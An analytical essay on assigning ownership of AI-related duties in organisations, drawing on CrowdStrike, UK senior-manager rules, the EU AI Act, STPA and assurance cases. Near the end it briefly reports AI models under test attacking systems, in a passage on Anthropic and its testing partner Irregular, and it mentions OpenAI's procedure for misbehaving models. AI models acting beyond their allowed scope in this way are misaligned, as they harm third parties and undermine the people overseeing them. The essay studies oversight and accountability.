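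At CrowdStrike, detection engineers wrote the rules, while the code that supplied the inputs was part of Falcon. That fits Conway's law quite well. But CrowdStrike has not said which teams maintained the definition file and the code, or how often those teams spoke, so the fit may be a coincidence.

### The case for separate reviewers

Many companies deliberately separate reviewers from builders, using an arrangement called the *three lines of defence*. The first line is the managers who run the business, own its risks and operate the controls. The second is the risk and compliance staff who set rules and challenge the managers' decisions. The third is internal audit, which checks the other two and reports to the board. Companies separate these roles because people who have built or bought a system have an incentive to think it is safe.

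Schellman's *The Enterprise Accountability Gap* (2026) argues that companies divide responsibility for AI too little. In its survey, 42% of organisations let one person, the chief information officer or head of IT, decide which AI to buy and adopt. Schellman says that in most of these organisations the same executive also answers for any harm, so the person assessing the risk has an incentive to call it low and no second department is there to object. Schellman sells independent assessments, so it benefits from this conclusion, but the point about incentives is sound.

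In their case against CrowdStrike, shareholders similarly alleged that the company had no quality assurance team separate from its developers, although it had certified that it met federal security requirements. One of those requirements, "Separation of Duties" in NIST's catalogue of controls, gives quality assurance and testing as an example of work for different individuals. CrowdStrike replied that the control does not require a separate team.

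*In re CrowdStrike Holdings, Inc. Securities Litigation* (U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas, 2026) left that dispute undecided. Judge Robert Pitman made no finding about whether the team existed. He found it plausible that two of CrowdStrike's statements about compliance were misleading, but dismissed the suit because the shareholders had not adequately alleged an intent to deceive or severe recklessness.

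If the allegation is true, CrowdStrike divided assurance too little. An independent tester might have asked why every test rule accepted any value in the 21st field. CrowdStrike now tests every field with a specific value and has hired two outside firms to review Falcon's code.

Separate reviewers still need somebody to act on what they find. When Capital One's internal auditors raised concerns, the board did not ensure that anyone acted on them. Merging the auditors with the managers would have made those concerns less likely to be raised.

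### Why post-mortems are weak evidence of cause

Most of the evidence for unowned gaps comes from accounts written after something went wrong, when the missing check is obvious. Reiman and Rollenhagen discuss two biases that affect such accounts. Hindsight bias makes an outcome seem more predictable than it was, and attribution error leads people to blame someone's character or competence when circumstances explain more. They also observe that major accidents have contradicted accepted safety theories, until someone explained the accidents afterwards in a way that fitted an existing theory.

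Selection is a further problem because companies seldom write post-mortems about periods without incidents. Even if a high share of failures had missing owners, that share would mean little without a comparison group. IBM's figure for AI policies at breached companies has the same limitation.

*Accident investigation* notes that some specialists therefore study ordinary operations to learn what makes them reliable. To study unowned gaps this way, researchers would count the necessary checks that have no capable owner in companies that have had no incident, then record which companies later come to harm.

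Investigators' methods also influence what they find. Lundberg and colleagues (2009), in *What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find*, examined eight manuals for accident investigators. All eight were based on what the researchers call a complex linear model, in which accidents result from chains of causes and effects. They concluded that the causes an investigation finds reflect the assumptions of its accident model, and that organisations typically then fix those causes. They analysed the manuals but did not watch investigators use them, so the study does not measure how often investigators overlook causes that their manual omits.

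The reports on Equifax and CrowdStrike fit this pattern. Congressional staff examined Equifax's management and found unclear lines of authority. CrowdStrike's engineers wrote a technical analysis and found faults in code, testing and release. Both sets of findings may be correct, but the two groups might well have found different causes if they had swapped cases. The same caution applies to sorting incidents by who had the duty, sight, authority and means to act, since in a large organisation at least one of the four will often be missing somewhere.

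The repairs companies make are not much better as evidence. Lundberg and colleagues (2010), in *What you find is not always what you fix*, studied how factors other than an accident's causes influence investigators' recommendations. Earlier research had identified cognitive and political biases. A company may appoint a new owner after an incident because the appointment is cheap and easy to announce.

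### What surveys of ownership measure

Surveys avoid part of the selection problem because they include organisations that have had no serious incident. In a report based on a survey of 250 IT and security leaders, HiddenLayer (2026), a company that sells AI security products, says that 73% of organisations have internal conflict over who owns AI security controls. HiddenLayer's *AI Threat Landscape 2026* (2026), the web page that promotes the same report, instead refers to research from more than 500 security professionals and does not explain the difference.

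The year before, HiddenLayer reported that 76% of organisations had an "ongoing internal debate" about which teams should control AI security. The two figures are not strictly comparable because the wording changed from "debate" to "conflict", a much stronger word. Even with identical questions, a random sample of 250 would have a margin of error of about 5.5 percentage points, so a fall from 76% to 73% could easily be chance.

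Conflict over ownership is also different from an unowned gap. Two teams may argue because both want to control the budget for AI security, and the controls might then have two capable owners. If nobody at a company has thought about a control, nobody will argue about it, and the company would count as free of conflict.

ISACA (2026), a professional association for IT auditors and security staff, asked over 3,400 people in those and related fields more direct questions. When asked who would ultimately be responsible if AI caused harm at their organisation, 28% named the board or executives, 18% the chief information or technology officer and 13% the chief information security officer, while 20% did not know. ISACA sells AI training and credentials, so it also benefits from evidence that organisations are poorly prepared.

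A company may have decided who is responsible even if an employee does not know. The question also concerns who would take the blame, which Sommerville would call consequential responsibility. A board that answers for harm may not have given anyone the task of preventing it.

ISACA's questions about stopping a system are more useful, because stopping one usually requires both a technical mechanism and a decision. Only 32% of respondents thought they could halt an AI system within an hour of a security incident, and 56% did not know how long it would take. Only 12% said their organisation had a documented process for shutting down or overriding AI systems and tested it regularly. These answers suggest that many organisations are poorly prepared, though they depend on what each respondent knew.

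None of these surveys establishes that divided assurance causes the problem, because none compares companies that divide the work with companies that do not. BSI's *The rise of AI accountability* (2026) considers the related question of whether a chief AI officer, an existing executive, a council or individual business units should be in charge of AI. It reports little evidence that any of these arrangements consistently outperforms the others or best prevents governance failures. BSI sells training and other services for ISO/IEC 42001, so it would have had a commercial reason to publicise a best arrangement if it had found one.

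## Ways of assigning the unowned duties

A company can fix a specific gap in responsibility without first deciding which executive should run AI. It has to find out which of the four conditions is missing (duty, sight, authority or means) and give it to one role. Regulators, standards bodies and engineers have proposed several ways to do this, but there is little evidence on how many failures any of them prevents.

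### Naming a senior manager

Since March 2016, British banks have had to name the individuals who answer for the main parts of their business. This requirement, part of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, followed a parliamentary inquiry into the 2008 financial crisis. The inquiry was concerned that senior bankers had avoided accountability by claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions, and said that "a buck that does not stop with an individual stops nowhere". The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers, gives this history in its *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020). The regime now also covers insurers and most other financial firms.

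Each senior manager needs approval from the PRA or the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how firms treat their customers. Every senior manager has a written statement of responsibilities, and the firm keeps a map of its management arrangements. The regulators prescribe certain responsibilities, such as whistleblowing and outsourcing, which the firm must divide among its senior managers. Each manager must take reasonable steps to control their own area.

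This procedure works best for a duty that the regulators have listed, because the firm has to name someone responsible for it. It can also keep executives better informed, because an executive who cannot plead ignorance has a strong reason to demand reports. The regime does much less for duties that nobody has listed or that belong to junior staff. It makes one executive responsible for a bank's internal operations and technology, but it would not have filled the roles that Equifax left empty, which were for owners of a single application.

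In the PRA's survey, 94% of senior managers and 96% of firms said the regime had improved behaviour in the industry. Reid, in *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR*, objects that the sample covered less than 10% of the 1,500 institutions concerned. A more serious problem is that a firm may hesitate to tell its regulator that the regulator's rules do not work, and the PRA advises caution for this reason. The PRA also cites a separate survey of bank employees, in which the share who thought their senior leaders took responsibility rose from 58% in 2016 to 66% in 2019. This is better evidence because employees were judging their superiors, but the survey had no comparison group and covered a widening range of staff.

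Other studies also rely on what people in the industry report. The trade association UK Finance surveyed 60 senior managers at 25 institutions and found more caution about risk, but less evidence of change among other staff, according to Mondaq's *Banks are now less likely to take risks*. *Does executive accountability enhance risk management and risk culture?* examined Australia's similar regime through a survey and 41 interviews at 15 organisations. It found that executives who felt more accountable managed risk more actively and carefully. None of these findings shows that making named people accountable reduced the number of failures.

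Formal discipline has been rare. In about four and a half years, the PRA received 16 notices that a firm had disciplined a senior manager for breaking the conduct rules, or one for every 490 senior roles. That could mean the regime prevents misconduct or that firms avoid reporting it. The senior insiders whom Hickman and Brener (2024) interviewed for *Accountability in UK Financial Services* disagreed about whether low enforcement was a sign of failure. Some reported clearer records of decisions, while others described a heavy burden of process and managers who "lawyer up".

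The government and both regulators want to halve that burden, according to HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers Certification Regime Consultation Response*. Under the first reforms, which took effect in April 2026, firms can send the regulators updated statements of responsibilities every six months instead of after each change. This saves work, but the regulators' copy may be months out of date. The PRA refused requests to let unapproved stand-ins fill senior roles for longer, partly because empty roles leave gaps in accountability (*PS12/26*, 2026).

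How the regime applies to AI is still unclear. In January 2026 a parliamentary committee asked the FCA to explain by the end of the year what level of assurance it expects from senior managers when AI causes harm (Regulation Tomorrow's *House of Commons Treasury Committee report on AI in financial services*). The FCA published examples of good and poor practice in October, covering subjects that include governance and accountability (LawFuel's *Law & AI*, 2026). David Rundle, a partner at law firm BCLP, complained in Investment Week (2026) that the examples did little to clarify what the regulator expects. In November the FCA reminded firms using AI agents that their obligations remain with the business and its senior managers (Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI*, 2026). The business and its senior managers are therefore responsible for an agent's mistakes, but a senior manager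 still has to appoint someone to read its alerts.

### Duties in the EU AI Act and ISO/IEC 42001

The EU AI Act assigns duties to companies according to their role. Its strictest rules cover high-risk systems, such as tools for screening job applicants. Article 17 requires the provider of such a system to run a quality management system that sets out the responsibilities of managers and other staff. Article 26 requires the deployer to follow the provider's instructions, monitor the AI system and report risks to the provider. The deployer must also assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

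Article 26 therefore covers most of what an owner needs. It addresses the kind of gap that the UK's data-protection regulator found at a recruitment company, which relied on recruiters to report unsuitable candidates but had never told them so. Under the Act, a deployer would have to report problems even if the provider had not asked it to.

Under Article 25, the furniture retailer would become the provider of a high-risk system if it used a general-purpose assistant to rank job applicants. It would then have all of a provider's duties, even if it had not changed any code. The original supplier would have to give it information and technical access, unless the supplier had clearly ruled out high-risk uses. Article 25 also requires the provider of a high-risk system to agree in writing with its component suppliers on the information and access they will give. The Dutch identity office had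 no such agreement for its passport-photo algorithm.

There is no evidence yet of how well these duties work, because they do not apply until December 2027, or August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety laws. They will require a good deal of documentation and negotiation from companies, and a small deployer may have to accept whatever terms a large supplier offers. A shop's refund assistant is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so the retailer would have to decide, without help from these articles, who compares its two limits.

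ISO/IEC 42001 is voluntary but covers a wider range of systems. Control A.3.2 in its Annex A requires an organisation to define and allocate roles for AI, and A.3.3 requires a way for people to report concerns. A.10.2 requires the organisation to divide responsibilities among itself, its suppliers, customers and other parties. A.10.3 requires a process for checking that what it buys fits its approach to responsible AI. To apply these controls, the retailer could list every duty for the assistant, assign each one to a single role, and ask the model's supplier to confirm its share in writing.

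A company can accept the duty in A.10.3 and still lack the information to perform it. The FCA discussed technology risks with about 140 financial firms in 2025 and reported that the firms found it a "challenge" to assess whether suppliers' use of AI fitted the firms' own risk frameworks (MLex's *UK FCA flags challenges overseeing AI use by third-party suppliers in finance*, 2026). If large banks struggle with this, a furniture retailer probably will too. The supplier controls are useful mainly when the contract also requires the supplier to disclose what the customer needs to know.

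### Owners for interfaces

Laws and standards allocate broad roles, but many gaps in AI deployments occur at specific connections between systems or teams. Iyer would give the owner of each connection a trigger that signals a problem and the power to contain the harm. For instance, the owner of an outside tool would get an alert when the tool's effects differ from its specification, and could block the tool or pin it to an earlier version. For a chain of agent actions, the trigger is a record of what the agent did, since a harmful chain may produce no error message.

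Iyer also points out that undoing a change in one team's system does not undo its effects elsewhere. If an updated fraud model causes the refund software to reject honest claims, the model's team can restore the old version in minutes, but the customers still won't have their refunds. Iyer would therefore give the owner of a boundary between teams the authority to repair the records on both sides.

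Suppose the furniture retailer lets its assistant change customers' bank details as well as pay refunds. Each action is acceptable alone, but a thief who gets into a customer's account could ask for both and have the refund sent to his own bank account. The retailer could assign the duty to prevent this as follows.

| Item | Assignment |
|---|---|
| Duty | Stop the assistant's permitted actions from combining into a wrongful payment |
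| Owner | The payments duty manager, a role that somebody holds at every hour |
| Trigger | A refund request within seven days of a change of bank details, or more than 15 refunds in an hour |
| Warning | A telephone call to the duty manager, then to a deputy after ten minutes |
| Power to stop | Switch off the refund tool without asking anyone, while order searches continue |
| If nobody answers | The refund tool switches itself off after 20 minutes |
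| Restart | The finance director, after reading the duty manager's account |
| Repair | The duty manager may correct bank details, recall payments and pay customers what they are owed |
| Test | The duty manager switches the tool off every quarter, using an everyday account |

A decision to stop a tool has to take effect in the tool itself. Jarmak observes that a review can record a rejection while the rejected action remains possible, and only a link between the decision and the software prevents this. Separating the right to stop a tool from the right to restart it follows the same reasoning as OpenAI's new procedure for misbehaving models.

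Iyer's model cannot show how well real owners perform. The proposal also leaves unclear who owns a boundary, because "jointly named producer+consumer" could mean one person whom both teams appoint or one person from each team. Appointing one person is safer, because two people could each wait for the other to act. It is usually better for that person to be on the receiving team, which sees the harm first.

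Round-the-clock cover is expensive, and the number of boundaries grows faster than the number of teams. Ten teams have up to 45 boundaries between pairs (10 × 9 ÷ 2), and twenty teams have up to 190. Most pairs exchange nothing, so a company can start with the connections through which an AI system spends money, deletes data or makes decisions about people.

### Finding a missing recipient with STPA

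A company can assign responsibility for an interface only if it knows the interface exists. Analysts can use System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method developed by the engineer Nancy Leveson, to look for these interfaces before an accident happens. STPA treats safety as a control problem, so it also covers accidents in which no component has broken.

The analysts first define the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that lead to them. They then draw the *control structure*, a diagram of who or what controls each process and what feedback the controller receives. Next they identify how each control action could be unsafe. Finally they work out what could cause each unsafe action.

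At the furniture retailer, the loss is money paid on false claims, and the hazard is that the assistant pays refunds above €50 without a clerk's approval. The controller is the finance director, who can suspend automatic refunds. An analyst using STPA considers four ways this action could be unsafe.

| Type of unsafe action | Example at the retailer |
|---|---|
| Not taken when needed | The director leaves refunds running while the tool breaks the €50 rule |
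| Taken when harmful | The director suspends refunds during a genuine recall of a dangerous chair |
| Taken too early or too late | The director suspends refunds on Monday, after a weekend of wrongful payments |
| Stopped too soon or continued too long | The director lifts the suspension before an engineer has corrected the limit |

The analysts explain the first row by tracing the feedback. The refund tool emails a nightly list of payments that broke the policy to a mailbox belonging to the project team that launched the assistant. That team disbanded in the spring, but the mailbox still accepts messages, so nobody gets an error and the finance director continues to believe that the tool enforces the rule. The loop has a controller with authority and a working sensor, but nobody receives the feedback.

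The analysts can now require that the list reach the duty manager each morning, and that the duty manager call the finance director if it contains any payment. They should also require a message on days with no violations, because an empty list and a broken report would otherwise look the same. These requirements address a lack of sight, and writing them can also expose a missing duty if the analysts discover that nobody had agreed to read the list.

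Leveson and John Thomas report in their *STPA Handbook* (2018) that in comparisons, STPA found all the accident scenarios that older methods found and many more, often involving software. They teach and promote the method, and finding more scenarios doesn't necessarily mean having fewer accidents. STPA also takes days of work by people from both layers, and its diagram needs revision whenever the system changes. An analyst who doesn't know about the nightly list will leave it out of the diagram, so the people who built the tool have to take part.

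### Arguing a claim across both layers

An *assurance case* is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Regulators of railways, nuclear plants and other dangerous industries often require one. The author starts with a claim and divides it into smaller claims until each can be supported directly. For the retailer, the main claim might be that the assistant pays no refund above €50 unless a clerk has examined the request. It needs at least four supporting claims:

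1. The policy sets the limit at €50. The signed policy is the evidence.
2. The refund tool sends every payment above its own limit to a clerk. Test results are the evidence.
3. The tool's limit is the same as the policy's limit.
4. The clerk examines each request and can stop the payment. Planted false claims supply the evidence.

Claims 1, 2 and 4 can all be true while the main claim is false, because the tool's limit could still be €100. Compliance staff can support claim 1 and engineers can support claim 2, but neither group has evidence for claim 3. Whoever writes the case cannot honestly finish it without asking someone to compare the figures. One comparison would support the claim only for that day, so the case also needs a continuing check, such as software that compares the two limits every night and alerts a named person when they differ.

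An assurance case is therefore well suited to duties that fall between two capable groups. It works only if someone is accountable for the main claim and can refuse to approve the deployment while a supporting claim lacks evidence. Otherwise the author can write under claim 3 that finance informs the web team of policy changes and cite the procedure that requires it, even though the procedure does not show that the two figures match.

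In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft's safety case had missed the danger. The barrister Charles Haddon-Cave concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that the people preparing the safety case had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years, and that the work had become a paperwork exercise. OpenAI faces a similar temptation to assume safety in the documentation it now wants for its large training runs, since the staff who write it will know that the company hopes to continue.

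It helps to have a reviewer who did not write the case try to refute it, starting with the claims supported only by documents. The company can also make the case expire whenever the model, the tools or the policy changes. The added cost of these precautions is hard to justify for a chatbot that only gives opening hours but reasonable for one that handles payments.

### Practising with the supplier

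Some gaps in responsibility between two companies appear only when both try to respond to the same incident. *AI incident response plans*, from the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), suggests asking employees who can stop a system, whom they should notify, and whether anyone has practised the plan. A supplier and its customer can also ask each other these questions.

Before an exercise, each company separately lists the tasks it would perform in an incident and those it expects the other to perform. The organisers then compare the lists. Any task that each company has assigned to the other has no owner. For Anthropic and its testing partner Irregular, checking that the test machines were offline might have been such a task, and comparing lists could have revealed it before the models attacked anyone.

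During the exercise, the supplier could load a faulty model into a test copy of the retailer's assistant, so that it starts approving claims it should refuse. Only one organiser at each company knows in advance. The two organisers record how long it takes for somebody to notice, for the warning to reach the person who can stop refunds, for that person to act, and for the supplier to hear about it. If the retailer stops refunds in ten minutes but takes two days to find the supplier's emergency number, the organisers know that the number needs to be easier to find.

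After a real incident, the two companies can write a shared post-mortem with a single timeline based on both companies' records. OpenAI and Hugging Face, for example, each held part of the evidence about the July breach. The post-mortem should also record what each side believed the other was doing, which separate accounts tend to omit.

Joint exercises show directly that a telephone number works and a person can press the switch, but nobody knows how many incidents they prevent. Lawyers may also object to a frank shared account because a court could later use it against either company. A supplier with thousands of customers cannot rehearse with each of them, but it could run one exercise for many at once and publish the scenario for the rest.

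### Scapegoats, bottlenecks and independence

Naming an owner can make matters worse if the person has no power. Once a supervisor is listed as the refund tool's owner, managers may stop looking for the problem, and after a loss they have someone to blame. The supervisor would then become what Elish calls a moral crumple zone. Bankers had a similar worry about the UK's senior managers regime. When the FCA interviewed 45 people from banks, trade associations and other bodies, some firms described an early "culture of fear" that had largely faded, according to PAM Insight's *Senior managers regime sparked fear among staff*.

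That experience is reassuring about executives but much less so about junior staff. A senior banker usually has a budget and access to lawyers, and is legally required to take only reasonable steps. A call-centre supervisor may have none of these protections. A company can reduce the danger by letting people decline a duty until they have tested whether they have the power to perform it. If an owner asks for money or access and a manager refuses, the company should record that the manager accepted the risk.

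A single owner can also become a bottleneck, because central approval can be slow. Under the UK regime, for example, the PRA took a median of 62 days to decide whether to approve a senior manager in the winter of 2024–25, and 28 days a year later, after it committed itself to faster decisions. A company whose head of AI had to approve every change to every assistant could easily develop similar delays, and busy teams would start to avoid the approval process. The owner of an interface should instead set limits within which others can make changes freely, and approve only changes that go beyond them. Deputies and automatic stops cover urgent cases.

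Bringing the two layers together may also weaken independent review. An internal auditor who helps the web team align its limits will later have to audit that work and may be slow to find fault with it. This is a good reason to keep the three lines of defence, but someone can still own the comparison. The head of the web platform can compare the limits every day as part of running the business. The auditor can then change one figure in a test copy, without warning, and see whether anybody notices.
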